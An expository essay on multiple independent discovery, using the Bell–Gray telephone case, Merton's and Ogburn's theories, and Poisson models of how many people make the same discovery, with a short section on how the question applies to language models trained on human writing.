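# Multiple independent discovery and invention as the recombination of existing ideas

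## What counts as the same discovery made twice

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both worked out calculus in the seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection in the nineteenth. Historians and sociologists have collected hundreds of such cases. Many of them conclude that inventors combine what already exists in their culture, so if one person had missed a discovery, someone else would soon have made it. Others answer that some ideas had only one discoverer and that nobody else seems to have been close. The telephone is among the most familiar examples, though people have argued since the 1880s about whether it was really invented twice.

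### Two filings on one day

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a way to send the human voice along a wire. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, filed a patent application. Elisha Gray, a professional inventor in Chicago, filed a caveat, a notice of an idea he still meant to develop. Gray's caveat arrived hours after Bell's application, according to Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*.

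Bell and Gray had both been trying to improve the telegraph. In 1872 Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, adopted a system that let two messages share a wire, one from each end, and anyone who could send many at once stood to become rich. Each man hoped to do this by giving every message its own musical pitch.

Gray's work began with an accident early in 1874. His nephew was giving himself mild electric shocks in the bathroom with a circuit that a vibrating metal reed opened and closed, and when he rubbed his hand on the zinc bathtub, it hummed at the pitch of the reed. Gray went on to build transmitters for such tones and a receiver in which an electromagnet shook a metal diaphragm. According to Hounshell, he could then reproduce complicated sounds at the far end of a wire but had no simple way to turn a voice into a current. He thought of one in October 1875, when he saw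 two boys playing with a "lovers' telegraph", a pair of cans joined by a taut string. The voice makes the bottom of the can vibrate, and Gray realised that if a wire ran from it into a liquid that conducts badly, the vibrations would vary the current. He already knew that a moving wire in a liquid could do this, because his old firm had sold liquid rheostats, which change the resistance of a circuit as a metal rod sinks further into a liquid.

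The transmitter Gray described in *Gray Caveat* is that assembly. The user talks into a chamber with a thin diaphragm stretched across its end, and a light metal rod runs from the diaphragm into a vessel of water, almost touching a second conductor at the bottom. The resistance changes as the rod moves. The receiver is an electromagnet and diaphragm of the kind he had been using since 1874, and Gray wrote that the invention modified the principle of his earlier patents for sending musical sounds.

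Bell knew less about electricity but much more about sound. His father was a well-known professor of elocution, and Bell had proposed a theory of vowel tones, then learned from a phonetician that the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz had already published it. Bell started from Helmholtz's book, which described using a vibrating tuning fork to interrupt an electric current, and the interrupted current to drive other forks. From late 1872 he tried to build a multiple telegraph this way, but his apparatus was crude because he had almost no mechanical skill. His luck improved when Gardiner Hubbard, a telegraph enthusiast whose deaf daughter he taught, began to pay for expert help. On 1 July 1875 Bell and his assistant sent what he called "vocal sounds", though not speech, between two instruments. In each, a reed fixed to a diaphragm moved near an electromagnet.

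Earlier devices switched a current on and off. In his application, *Improvement in Telegraphy*, Bell proposed the general principle of using an "undulatory" current, whose strength rises and falls gradually in the same shape as the vibrations of the air. According to Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, an on-off current carries a sound's pitch but loses its loudness and timbre, so it can transmit a tune but not speech. Bell preferred to produce the undulations by moving a magnetised reed in front of a coil. He also briefly mentioned varying the resistance of the circuit by dipping a wire more or less deeply into "mercury or some other liquid". His fifth claim covered sending "vocal or other sounds" by undulatory currents.

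Neither Bell nor Gray had yet transmitted a sentence. Bell did so on 10 March 1876, three days after his patent issued, using a liquid transmitter. Gray let the matter drop. His attorney told his financial backer that filing a full application the next day could still hold up Bell's patent, but advised against it, and the backer wanted Gray to concentrate on the multiple telegraph. A few months earlier, Gray had written that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present".

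### Independence, and finding the same thing

The telephone counts as a discovery made twice only if Bell and Gray worked independently and invented the same thing. People have disputed both conditions.

Bell and Gray each knew roughly what the other was working on. Bell heard about Gray's tone experiments in the spring of 1874 and at once worked faster. By the summer of 1875, Hounshell writes, each suspected the other of spying, and Gray knew that autumn that Bell was pursuing speech. A much more serious charge reached the Supreme Court in 1887, when Bell's company was suing its competitors. The competitors' lawyers alleged that Bell's attorneys had learned the contents of Gray's caveat from the patent examiner, and had then secretly added the passage on variable resistance, and the claim that rests on it, to an application already on file. Their evidence was that both were missing from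 a draft Bell had given to George Brown, who was to help him get a British patent.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the charge in 1888. The judges noted that Brown's copy differed from the application in more than thirty other places and was full of erasures, so it was probably an earlier draft. They also cited a letter of 4 May 1875 in which Bell discussed varying the resistance with Hubbard, nine months before Gray filed anything. The examiner, Zenas Wilber, swore in 1886 that he had shown Bell Gray's drawing and taken a hundred dollars from him, but Wilber had sworn the opposite the year before, and Bell denied the story under oath. The letter seems the better evidence because it predates the quarrel. It does not show when Bell wrote the disputed passage, and Hounshell still thought it unclear what precedents Bell had relied on for a variable-resistance transmitter.

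Whether the two inventions were the same depends on how one describes them. On the eve of the first telephone trial, in January 1879, Bell wanted his lawyer, Chauncey Smith, to present the undulatory current as the invention, but Smith insisted on presenting it as the sending of speech. Beauchamp recounts that the other side had come ready to prove that the undulatory current was old, and so had prepared for the wrong argument. American courts later read Bell's fifth patent claim as covering every form of telephone, a reading that a leading British electrical journal called "a preposterous proposition".

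Whether Bell and Gray invented the same thing depends on how broad the description is. If it covers only a particular machine, they invented different things, since Bell relied mainly on a moving magnet and Gray on a rod in water. If it covers any sending of sound by electricity, it also includes the work of the German schoolmaster Johann Reis, who built a device for reproducing music and the voice in 1861 and called it the "telephone". The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a description between these two, a continuous current whose strength copies the vibrations of the voice. Bell and Gray both meet it, and the judges held that Reis did not. By this description, the telephone would still have had two inventors even if the accusation against Bell's attorneys were true. Gray alone would then deserve the credit for the liquid transmitter, but Bell's magnetic instruments of July 1875 came months before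 the caveat.

Anyone who counts duplicated discoveries also has to decide whether to include people who came forward later to say they had been first, and a generous compiler will end up with a longer list. Daniel Drawbaugh, a mechanic from a village in Pennsylvania, maintained in the 1880s that he had built talking telephones years before Bell. His backers produced between three and four hundred witnesses, but he had no drawing or memorandum from the time. When the parties tested reproductions of his early instruments in 1882, they heard an occasional word but no sentences, and the Supreme Court rejected his claim.

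### Four terms

A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, whether at the same time or years apart. The sociologist Robert Merton, who gave the subject much of its vocabulary, shortened the term from "independent multiple discoveries" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Independence here means only that none of them took the discovery itself from another, so two chemists who have read the same journals can still produce a multiple.

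A *singleton* is a discovery known to have been made only once. The eighteenth-century chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, other people later made the same discoveries independently. Until someone went through his papers, each of those later discoverers could have seemed to be the only one. An apparent singleton may have an unpublished duplicate, or it may have stopped other people from finishing work they had begun.

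The *stock of knowledge* is the ideas, tools, materials and methods available to inventors at a given time and place. Merton wrote that knowledge and tools accumulate in a "cultural store", and thought that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the right ones are there and enough people attend to the problem. *Recombination* means making something new by joining elements already in the stock. Gray's telephone is a clear example. He took the diaphragm from a toy, the liquid resistance from a commercial rheostat, and the receiver from his own earlier work.

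### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on multiples often quickly infer a theory of progress from the number of duplicated discoveries. (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* reprints part of a 2025 essay by Brian Potter, who suggests that a high rate of multiple invention would point to broad historical forces and a very low one to a small number of geniuses. He adds that would-be inventors draw on the same pool of technologies and materials, so they tend to reach similar solutions. This is a sensible first reading, but it combines three questions that can have different answers. They are whether someone else would have made the discovery anyway, whether the discoverer assembled it from existing parts, and whether the discoverer's ability mattered.

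Oxygen is a clear case of the same discovery made twice. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated the gas in the 1770s without the other's help. Both used known methods of heating substances and collecting what came off, but the gas itself was new to chemistry. They had to find it by experiment, and they could not have worked out how a candle burns in it by combining what chemists already believed. So a discovery may be close to inevitable and still add something that existing ideas did not contain.

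By contrast, it is hard to imagine that somebody else was about to build one of the receivers Gray made in 1874. It was a violin with its strings removed and a silver plate fixed to the soundboard. When the operator held one wire of the circuit and rubbed the plate with his fingers, the violin sounded the transmitter's note. Gray had combined ordinary objects with an effect his nephew had stumbled on. Recombining existing ideas therefore doesn't guarantee a second inventor, because the number of possible combinations is enormous and people try only a few of them.

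Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, so mathematics did not depend on either man alone, but this doesn't show that an ordinary mathematician of the day would have managed it. Merton thought multiple discovery was compatible with genius because a genius does alone what several lesser scientists would eventually have done between them. Gray and Bell brought different kinds of ability to the telephone. Gray was the better electrician and had a workable design, but he misjudged its value. Bell's advantages were his knowledge of speech and his stubborn belief that people would want to talk over a wire. Someone else in Bell's place might have had the same parts and continued with the multiple telegraph, as Hubbard kept urging Bell to do.

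A multiple shows that at least two people succeeded, but usually not how many tried. If two people solve a problem that a thousand have worked on, the solution came much closer to being missed than if only two had tried and both succeeded. Merton made this point himself, and warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified.

### Systems that learn from human writing

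The same questions now come up about machines. A language model is a computer program that, given a passage of text, assigns a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers build a model by running a program with billions of adjustable numbers over an enormous quantity of writing, called the training text, which includes books, articles, web pages and computer code. They repeatedly adjust the numbers to bring the predictions closer to what actually came next. They then usually train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a computer can check.

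A model's training text is a very large written sample of the stock of knowledge, so the old argument about inventors applies readily to models. Suppose a model produces a proof that no mathematician recognises. The first thing to check is whether the model found it independently, because the proof may be in the training text, in an obscure journal or under different notation, and the model may have reproduced it. If it isn't there, one can ask whether people would have found it before long, whether it combines ideas that were all in the text, and how much the model's own capacities contributed. Some of this is easier to investigate with a model than with a person, since developers can in principle search the training text, whereas nobody can list everything Bell had read. The comparison is limited, though, because Gray got his start from a humming bathtub, and a model trained only on text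 could use such an observation only if someone had written it down, unless its developers also let it run experiments and learn from the results.

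## The view that discoveries come from the state of knowledge

In 1917 the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used Bell and Gray as evidence for a theory of history. His essay, *The Superorganic*, argued against explaining a civilisation by the inborn talents of its people. He thought duplicated discoveries showed that culture has a history of its own, which no individual steers. Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet both liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, and their results were announced at a single scientific meeting. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where the unseen planet Neptune had to be. Four Americans discovered anaesthetics in 1845 and 1846. Patent records alone, Kroeber wrote, would reveal "the inexorable order that prevails in the advance of civilization". His last example, the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in one summer, is weak because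 both parties knew the pole was there and knew about each other.

The sociologist William Ogburn gave a fuller reason for this view. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), he was as important to the sociology of technology as Merton was to the sociology of science. Ogburn accepted that inventors are abler than average. But every population has some very able people, and the range of ability may stay the same over centuries while the number of inventions rises enormously. He thought the growing stock of knowledge explained much of the rise. Need could not explain it, because people in earlier times wanted to stop their babies dying at least as urgently as his contemporaries did, but lacked the medicine. Ogburn also made the separate claim that inventors mostly combine existing parts.

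### The list of 148 cases

In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 multiples. They took the cases from histories of practical mechanical inventions and of sciences from astronomy to psychology. Each entry is a short title followed by names and dates.

| Entry | Discoverers and dates |
|---|---|
| Sun spots | Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner and Harriot (all 1611) |
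| Calculus | Newton (1671), Leibniz (1676) |
| Geometry that contradicts Euclid's axiom on parallel lines | Bolyai (1826–33), Gauss? (1829), Lobachevsky (1836–40?) |
| Colour photography | Cros (1869), Du Hauron (1869) |
| Keeping germs out of wounds | Lister (1867), Guérin (1871) |
| Telescope ("claimed by") | Della Porta (1558), Digges (1571), Lippershey (1608), Galileo (1609) and others |

Ogburn and Thomas were open about how much judgement this took. Where historians disagreed, they followed the majority. They put question marks beside doubtful names and dates, and wrote "claimed by" where there was still a dispute. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 seemed too different from William Harvey's in 1616. But they kept the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked it out in much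 more scientific detail than Immanuel Kant. They wrote that their most serious difficulty was that one person's version was often more complete than another's.

The list is good evidence that duplicates are common, which was its purpose. It doesn't show what share of discoveries are multiples, because Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries in the same books that were credited to only one person. Ogburn thought a list of those would mean little. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again, so the record would show a single inventor whether or not other people could have made it.

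### Why a single discoverer needs explaining

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Merton argued that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need the special explanation. Most people assume the reverse, that a discovery normally has one author and duplicates are curiosities. In a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Many singletons, on this view, are *forestalled multiples*, discoveries that others would have made had the first one not been published. Suppose ten chemists are working towards the same result and one of them publishes. The other nine read the paper and turn to something else, and historians later find one discoverer, just as they would if nobody else had been close.

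If discoveries come from the state of knowledge, people who were beaten to one should have left traces, which Merton looked for. Some are in unpublished papers. Cavendish had measured how electrical force weakens with distance before Charles Coulomb did, but hardly anyone knew until James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical researches in 1879. Merton also found scientists who said in print that they had nearly finished their work when they read somebody else's version. Some dropped it, while others published anyway and added a note conceding that they had come second. He reasoned that many more had switched to other work without telling anyone.

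Scientists also take precautions against being beaten to a discovery. The French Academy of Sciences accepted sealed and dated notes, so that an author could later prove he had an idea first without revealing it in the meantime. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, who in 1828 described men of science as haunted by the thought that a competitor might get there before them. He also describes the BioSciences Information Exchange, an American service of the 1950s that aimed to spare researchers the distress of learning, with the manuscript ready to post, that someone else had done the work. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) discussed James Watson's memoir of the discovery of the structure of DNA. He was struck most by the race for priority against a rival Watson was determined to beat.

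The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for Merton's reversal. It is strong evidence in crowded fields, where scientists usually have some idea who their rivals are. Watson, for example, was right that others wanted the structure of DNA. It is much weaker evidence when only one person had thought to ask the question, because that person had no rivals to worry about. Scientists may also be wrong about how close their rivals are.

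Some apparent multiples may not be independent, because people forget where they got an idea and later take it for their own. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, and Merton discussed it at length. The statistician W. Allen Wallis co-wrote a 1956 textbook that numbered each table by the page it appeared on. When an economist wrote to tell him that a 1932 handbook had done the same, Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office and that he might have looked at it and forgotten. The pharmacologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for an experiment that proved nerves send signals by chemicals. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had set out the basic idea eighteen years before that night.

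If historians could identify cases like Wallis's, the list of multiples would be shorter. These cases fit the broad claim that people get their ideas from their culture, but they are not evidence that a second person would have had the idea without help.

### One person doing the work of many

Writers had long contrasted a heroic theory, in which geniuses make all the basic advances, with an environmental theory, in which much the same advances would have happened without them. Merton thought the two theories conflicted only in their extreme forms, because other people would eventually have matched a genius's work, but it would have taken a group of them to do it.

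His main example was the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber went through about 400 of Kelvin's 661 scientific papers and addresses, and found him acknowledging at least 32 discoveries that somebody else had also made. About thirty other scientists had made them. A few, such as Helmholtz, were as eminent as Kelvin, and the rest were competent but are little known today. Kelvin had made by himself the same discoveries that the others had made between them.

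This account explains how losing a great scientist could slow a field down without stopping it. But Kelvin's 32 cases are, by definition, the ones where someone else made the same discovery, so they can't show that others would have made the rest of his discoveries. Anyone who publishes hundreds of papers will also make the same discoveries as other people fairly often, even if nobody else could have produced some of their other work.

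The account also depends on enough scientists working on the same problem. Avoiding "wasteful duplication" was fashionable among funders, and Merton warned that if a funder supports only one team on each hard problem, the solution may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. He also pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed, so a second discovery of the same thing gives the field another chance to take it in.

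### Whether they found the same thing

As with the telephone, whether two people made the same thing can depend on how broadly one describes it, and critics have raised this objection to whole lists of multiples. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that compilers of such lists confuse a class of inventions with a single invention. The historian Edward Constant made the same point in *On the Diversity and Co-Evolution of Technological Multiples* (1978), using examples such as the steam turbine. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented steam turbines, but they solved different engineering problems. De Laval let steam expand in one step through a nozzle to drive a small wheel at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. Parsons sent steam through many rows of blades, each using a little of the pressure, so that his machine could turn more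 slowly and drive a generator.

The best-known study of this kind is *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), by the historian Thomas Kuhn. Energy conservation is the principle that energy changes form while the total stays the same. Ogburn and Thomas had listed five discoverers: Mayer (1843), and Joule, Helmholtz, Colding and Thomson (all 1847). Kuhn found twelve people, not including Thomson, who had grasped at least part of the idea, nearly all of them between 1830 and 1850.

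Four of the twelve people Kuhn lists stated a general principle and attached numbers to it, but they started in very different ways. Julius Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, noticed in the tropics that his patients' venous blood was unusually red, and began to think about how the body produces heat. James Joule measured the heat that electric currents and turning paddles generate. Ludvig Colding, a Danish engineer, believed that the forces of nature could not perish and tested this by measuring friction. Helmholtz began from the impossibility of perpetual motion and wrote a mathematical treatise.

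The other eight had less of the theory. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn dealt only with heat and mechanical work, and calculated the rate at which one converts into the other. Michael Faraday, William Grove, Justus von Liebig and Karl Friedrich Mohr described a single force that could appear as heat, electricity or motion and could never be destroyed. Kuhn concluded that these men had not all discovered the same thing. Each had some of the pieces that physicists soon put together, and we recognise the pieces as one discovery because we already know the finished theory.

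Kuhn still thought the state of knowledge explained why so many pieces appeared within about twenty years. Since 1800 physicists had found one conversion after another: the battery turned chemical change into electric current, a current produced magnetism, and a moving magnet produced a current. Engineers who compared engines had made mechanical work a standard quantity. Several of the twelve had also absorbed *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophical movement that looked for one force behind all natural phenomena. Brooke remarks that simultaneous discoveries appeal to philosophers partly because they seem to show that data pile up until a new idea becomes irresistible. Kuhn's case does not fit that picture well, since several of the twelve also drew on philosophy.

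The study therefore undermines any tally that counts "energy conservation" as one discovery made by five people. It supports a looser claim, that when the materials for a theory become common, several people will start producing parts of it at about the same time.

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went further in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). He argued that work becomes a discovery when a scientific community accepts it as one, so people also decide whether two discoveries are the same, often while arguing about credit. Some of the quarrels Merton collected are evidence for this, because the people involved could not agree on whether there was one idea or two. Pierre Janet suggested that Sigmund Freud had merely borrowed his ideas, and Freud replied that psychoanalysis was independent of Janet's work and went far beyond it. Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of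 taking his theory of the "political class" and renaming it the theory of the "elite".

But in mathematics it is often obvious that two people found the same thing, whatever a historian chooses to call it. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that appear in the formulas for adding up powers, such as the first hundred squares or cubes. Seki Takakazu found them in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland, and their books came out in 1712 and 1713, after both men had died. In a passage reprinted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier judge the two discoveries independent, but too specific to be the inevitable result of any general trend in the science. I think this is a difficulty for Kroeber as well as for his critics. Seki and Bernoulli worked in very different mathematical traditions, so they may have agreed because they asked the same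 question about whole numbers, which has only one answer.

The scientists who stopped work after reading a rival's paper are also a partial reply to Brannigan, because they recognised the duplicate at the time, even though it was against their interests. Before any historian had grouped their work together, the Norwegian mathematician Niels Abel learned that Carl Jacobi had anticipated him and needed some brandy to steady himself, according to a letter to Gauss that Merton cites.

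Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to avoid such judgements. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. They treated such papers as functionally equivalent, found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, and concluded that Merton's core argument was right. Their rule is consistent and can be applied to far more papers than a historian could examine. But two papers can displace an old one by solving its problem in different ways, as de Laval's and Parsons's turbines both offered an alternative to the piston engine. Schmookler would probably have said that Li, Lin and Wu, like Ogburn and Thomas, were counting different solutions as the same discovery.

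### Whether anything could count against it

Merton's reversal has a more awkward weakness. If two people make a discovery, that supports him, and if only one does, he can answer that publication stopped the others. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics fault the theory for not accounting for singletons. I think the trouble is nearly the opposite, because the theory can explain any singleton this way, so none could count against it.

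Ogburn's version has the same problem with timing. He thought the wheel had probably been invented only once, and he asked why, since a load dragged over rolling logs by an animal might have suggested it. He answered that logs and animals were not enough. The invention might also have required certain cutting tools, metals, kinds of ground or an urgent need. He thought a full account of the conditions would settle the question, but admitted that such an account was hard to give. If the missing condition is always whatever the inventor's society turns out to have had, no late or solitary invention can count against the view.

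Merton has two reasonable replies. First, his evidence is about particular cases, so a historian can check any singleton for signs that someone else was close, such as an abandoned manuscript, a sealed note or a disappointed letter. Finding none in one case proves little, but if thorough searches kept finding none, the presumption that others were close would become hard to defend. Second, the claim can be turned into a prediction of how long the world would have waited for the next discoverer. This can be tested where other researchers did not know of the first discovery because it was kept secret, was published in a country with little outside contact, or went unread, as Mendel's did. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* discusses attempts to measure how often scientists duplicate one another's work.

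Merton's claim that all discoveries are multiples "in principle" sets no time limit, so a second discovery three hundred years later would fit it as well as one the following spring. The claim that someone else would have made most discoveries in a busy field within ten years is narrower, and it could turn out to be false.

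## The view that multiples are what chance produces

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded people, each grabbing an apple at random from a tree that holds a thousand. Some apples end up with two or three hands on them, and many with none. Price thought duplicated discoveries might happen the same way. If so, Merton had read too much into them, because two people can grab the same apple even though nobody was bound to pick it.

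### A small chance, taken many times

Suppose a hundred chemists each have an independent one in a hundred chance of making a certain discovery. On average, one succeeds, but the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is also about 37%, and the chance that exactly two do is about 18%.

When many people each have a small chance, the result depends almost entirely on the average number of successes, written μ. This is the number of people multiplied by the chance each one has. The probability that exactly *k* people make the discovery is then

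$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\,\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare, separate events. For a mean of 1, *The Poisson Distribution*, a set of teaching notes, gives these values:

| People who make the discovery | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
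| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

In this imaginary science, more than a third of possible discoveries are never made and about a quarter become multiples. Multiples make up 42% of the discoveries that are made. A historian would have no record of the discoveries that are never made, and might well conclude from the many multiples that discoveries are inevitable.

The formula also makes it possible to calculate how much duplicated effort a problem needs before a solution becomes highly probable, a question that Merton raised in 1963 and said he had barely formulated. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 1 − *e*^(−μ). To make this 95%, enough people must try that an average of three succeed. But then 80% of possible discoveries would be multiples and only 15% would be singletons, and there would be as many discoveries with three discoverers as with two, which is quite different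 from real lists of multiples.

### Merton's 264 cases

Merton reported in 1961 that he and Barber had examined 264 multiples. There were 179 doublets (two discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets, 8 sextuplets, one discovery made by seven people and two made by nine. Price compared these counts with a Poisson curve with a mean of 1. For a thousand possible discoveries, the curve predicts 184 doublets and 61 triplets, which is close to the observed counts.

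The mean can also be estimated from the list itself. Merton's list has no singletons, and nobody can list the discoveries that were never made, but the formula fixes the ratio between any two neighbouring counts. The ratio of *P*(2) to *P*(3) is 3/μ. Merton had 179 doublets and 51 triplets, a ratio of 3.51, so μ is about 0.85. Multiplying the number of triplets by μ/4 then predicts about 11 quadruplets, multiplying that by μ/5 predicts the number of quintuplets, and so on.

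| Discoverers | Merton's count | Predicted from his doublets and triplets (μ ≈ 0.85) | Price's curve (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | used for the estimate | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | used for the estimate | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate predicts 13 discoveries with four or more discoverers, but Merton had 34. The failure is worst for discoveries with the most discoverers. Both curves predict fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but there are eleven.

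The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of summaries of his own papers, nevertheless reports, correctly, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Doublets and triplets make up 230 of Merton's 264 cases, so a curve that gets those two numbers roughly right will account for about 99% of the variation even if it misses every sextuplet. The curve can therefore fit typical multiples well and exceptional ones badly.

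The exceptional cases affect the estimate of how many possible discoveries nobody makes. If the counts followed a Poisson curve, every pair of neighbouring counts would give the same mean. Merton's doublets and triplets give 0.85, his triplets and quadruplets 1.33, and his quadruplets and quintuplets 1.76, though the last figure rests on small numbers. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes would be 43%, 26% or 17%, depending on the pair used.

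Some of the excess at the top may come from the way compilers describe discoveries. An entry with six names is more likely than an entry with two to cover several things under one title, as "energy conservation" did. Splitting such entries would bring the list closer to the curve. But Simonton thought that compilers had also missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. Adding the missing doublets would lower the estimated mean and make the sextuplets even harder to explain.

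### What Simonton concluded

In his 1978 paper Simonton drew two conclusions from the fit. The first was that discoveries are too improbable to avoid a large proportion of total failures, so the progress of science is largely undetermined. The second was that luck matters so much that the great-genius theory is no better than the theory that society makes discoveries inevitable.

The next year Simonton compared chance, genius and the *zeitgeist* (the spirit of the times) as explanations of multiples. The zeitgeist was roughly the explanation Ogburn and Merton favored. He used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. In two tests he looked at how many multiples have two, three or more discoverers, in science as a whole and within each discipline. In the other two he checked whether eminent people take part in more multiples and whether they tend to make the discovery first. Chance did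 best, followed by the zeitgeist. He still put chance first in a 2004 book on scientific creativity.

Chance and the state of knowledge can both be part of the explanation, because the formula doesn't explain why μ has the value it has. Before anyone had a battery, the mean number of people who would invent the telephone was zero. By 1876 it was much higher, because the parts were for sale and Western Union had made crowded wires a problem worth solving. Simonton's own 1979 paper ended by combining features of all three theories. The serious disagreement with Merton is about how large μ usually is. Merton's argument requires it to be several, at least in busy fields, while Price and Simonton thought it was about one.

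### Whether one discovery stops the next

The Poisson formula treats scientists like people picking apples blindfolded, who do not know what the others have picked, so it leaves out the effect of reading journals. As Merton had pointed out, a chemist who is working toward a result and sees it in print will usually drop the work, so one success should make the next less likely.

Brannigan, the sociologist who argued that communities decide what counts as a discovery, published *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* with Richard Wanner in 1983. The paper proposed that a "contagious" Poisson model would explain the counts better than the ordinary one. In the contagious model, new discoverers appear at a rate of α + β*k*, where *k* is the number of people who have already made the discovery. If β is zero, earlier successes have no effect on the rate,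 and the model reduces to the ordinary Poisson. Brannigan and Wanner argued for a negative β, meaning that each success makes another less likely because news of it spreads. They presented this as support for a zeitgeist theory in which communication plays a large part.

Simonton replied in 1986. In an ordinary Poisson distribution the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, equals the mean. A negative β makes the variance smaller than the mean, and a positive β makes it larger. Simonton found the variance and the mean so nearly equal that the contagious model and the simple one made almost the same predictions. Both implied that more than a third of possible discoveries would never be made, and he called these "nulltons". He also estimated β from his own collection, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's. It was small and positive in all three, whereas Brannigan and Wanner needed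 it to be negative.

The counts in the table above support his claim about the sign of β. If β were negative, the mean estimated from neighbouring counts should fall as the number of discoverers rises, but in Merton's list it increases.

But this does not show that publication has no effect. Some problems attract many more solvers than others, which raises the variance of the counts. Publication lowers it by stopping people who were about to succeed. If both happen at once, the counts reflect only the net effect, and a small positive β could result from two large effects that nearly cancel. In that case Merton's forestalled multiples might be very common even though the final counts look like chance. Suppose that an average of three people would have made each discovery, but the first one's paper usually reaches the others in time to stop them. Most such discoveries would be recorded as singletons,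 although each had a 95% chance of being made.

In another 1986 paper, Simonton built six computer models that all began from the same chance process. He then added complications, such as scientists telling each other about successes and failures, or some discoveries being easier than others. According to Simonton, the models produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody would ever make. A list of multiples therefore can't settle how many discoveries would never be made, which is the number that matters most to the argument, and his figure of more than a third depends on the simplest models being right.

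Communication also helps to explain why co-discoverers are often only a few years apart, which chance alone does not explain. In a further paper, Simonton accepted that communication would produce these short gaps by restricting later discoveries. People who finish before the news arrives become co-discoverers, and most of the others stop.

### Long tails

Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also tested the Poisson model. They began with 12,564 papers published between 1900 and 2020 that each had at least a hundred citations and had strongly displaced an earlier paper. They grouped papers that shared a most-cited reference and used Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to identify 624 multiples. They then compared the distribution of papers per multiple with a Poisson curve, and did the same for Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's enlarged collection of 1,434, and 880 multiples from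 a database of protein structures.

All four had long tails, meaning far more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson curve predicts. Li and colleagues fitted a power law instead, in which doubling the number of discoverers always divides the number of cases by the same factor. Merton's counts roughly fit this pattern. He had 179 doublets and 17 quadruplets, about a tenth as many, and 51 triplets and 8 sextuplets, about a sixth as many. A Poisson curve estimated from his doublets and triplets predicts only about a quarter of one sextuplet, not 8. The paper's main text gives no statistic for how much better the power law fits, but the Poisson curve clearly fails on Merton's list.

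Citation data might produce a long tail whatever scientists did, because a few famous papers attract an enormous number of citations, so scientists will also write more papers meant to replace them. Li and colleagues checked the other three collections partly to rule this out. This is a good check because the historical lists do not depend on citations. But lists that lump different discoveries under one title could have long tails because of the lumping. The protein cases may have a similar problem, because they count two proteins as the same if they are more than 50% similar.

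Li and colleagues treat the Poisson curve as Merton's own model, although Price and Simonton had used it to argue against him. They accept that the long tails contradict it but still agree with Merton that discoveries arise from their historical context and are inevitable. They argue mainly from examples. Alan Turing's 1936 work on what a machine can compute built on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, and Alonzo Church had dealt with the same problem earlier that year by a different method. James Watson and Francis Crick replaced Linus Pauling's incorrect three-stranded model of DNA, and so did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Li and colleagues write that if history had gone differently, science might have used Church's framework and Franklin's and would still have advanced.

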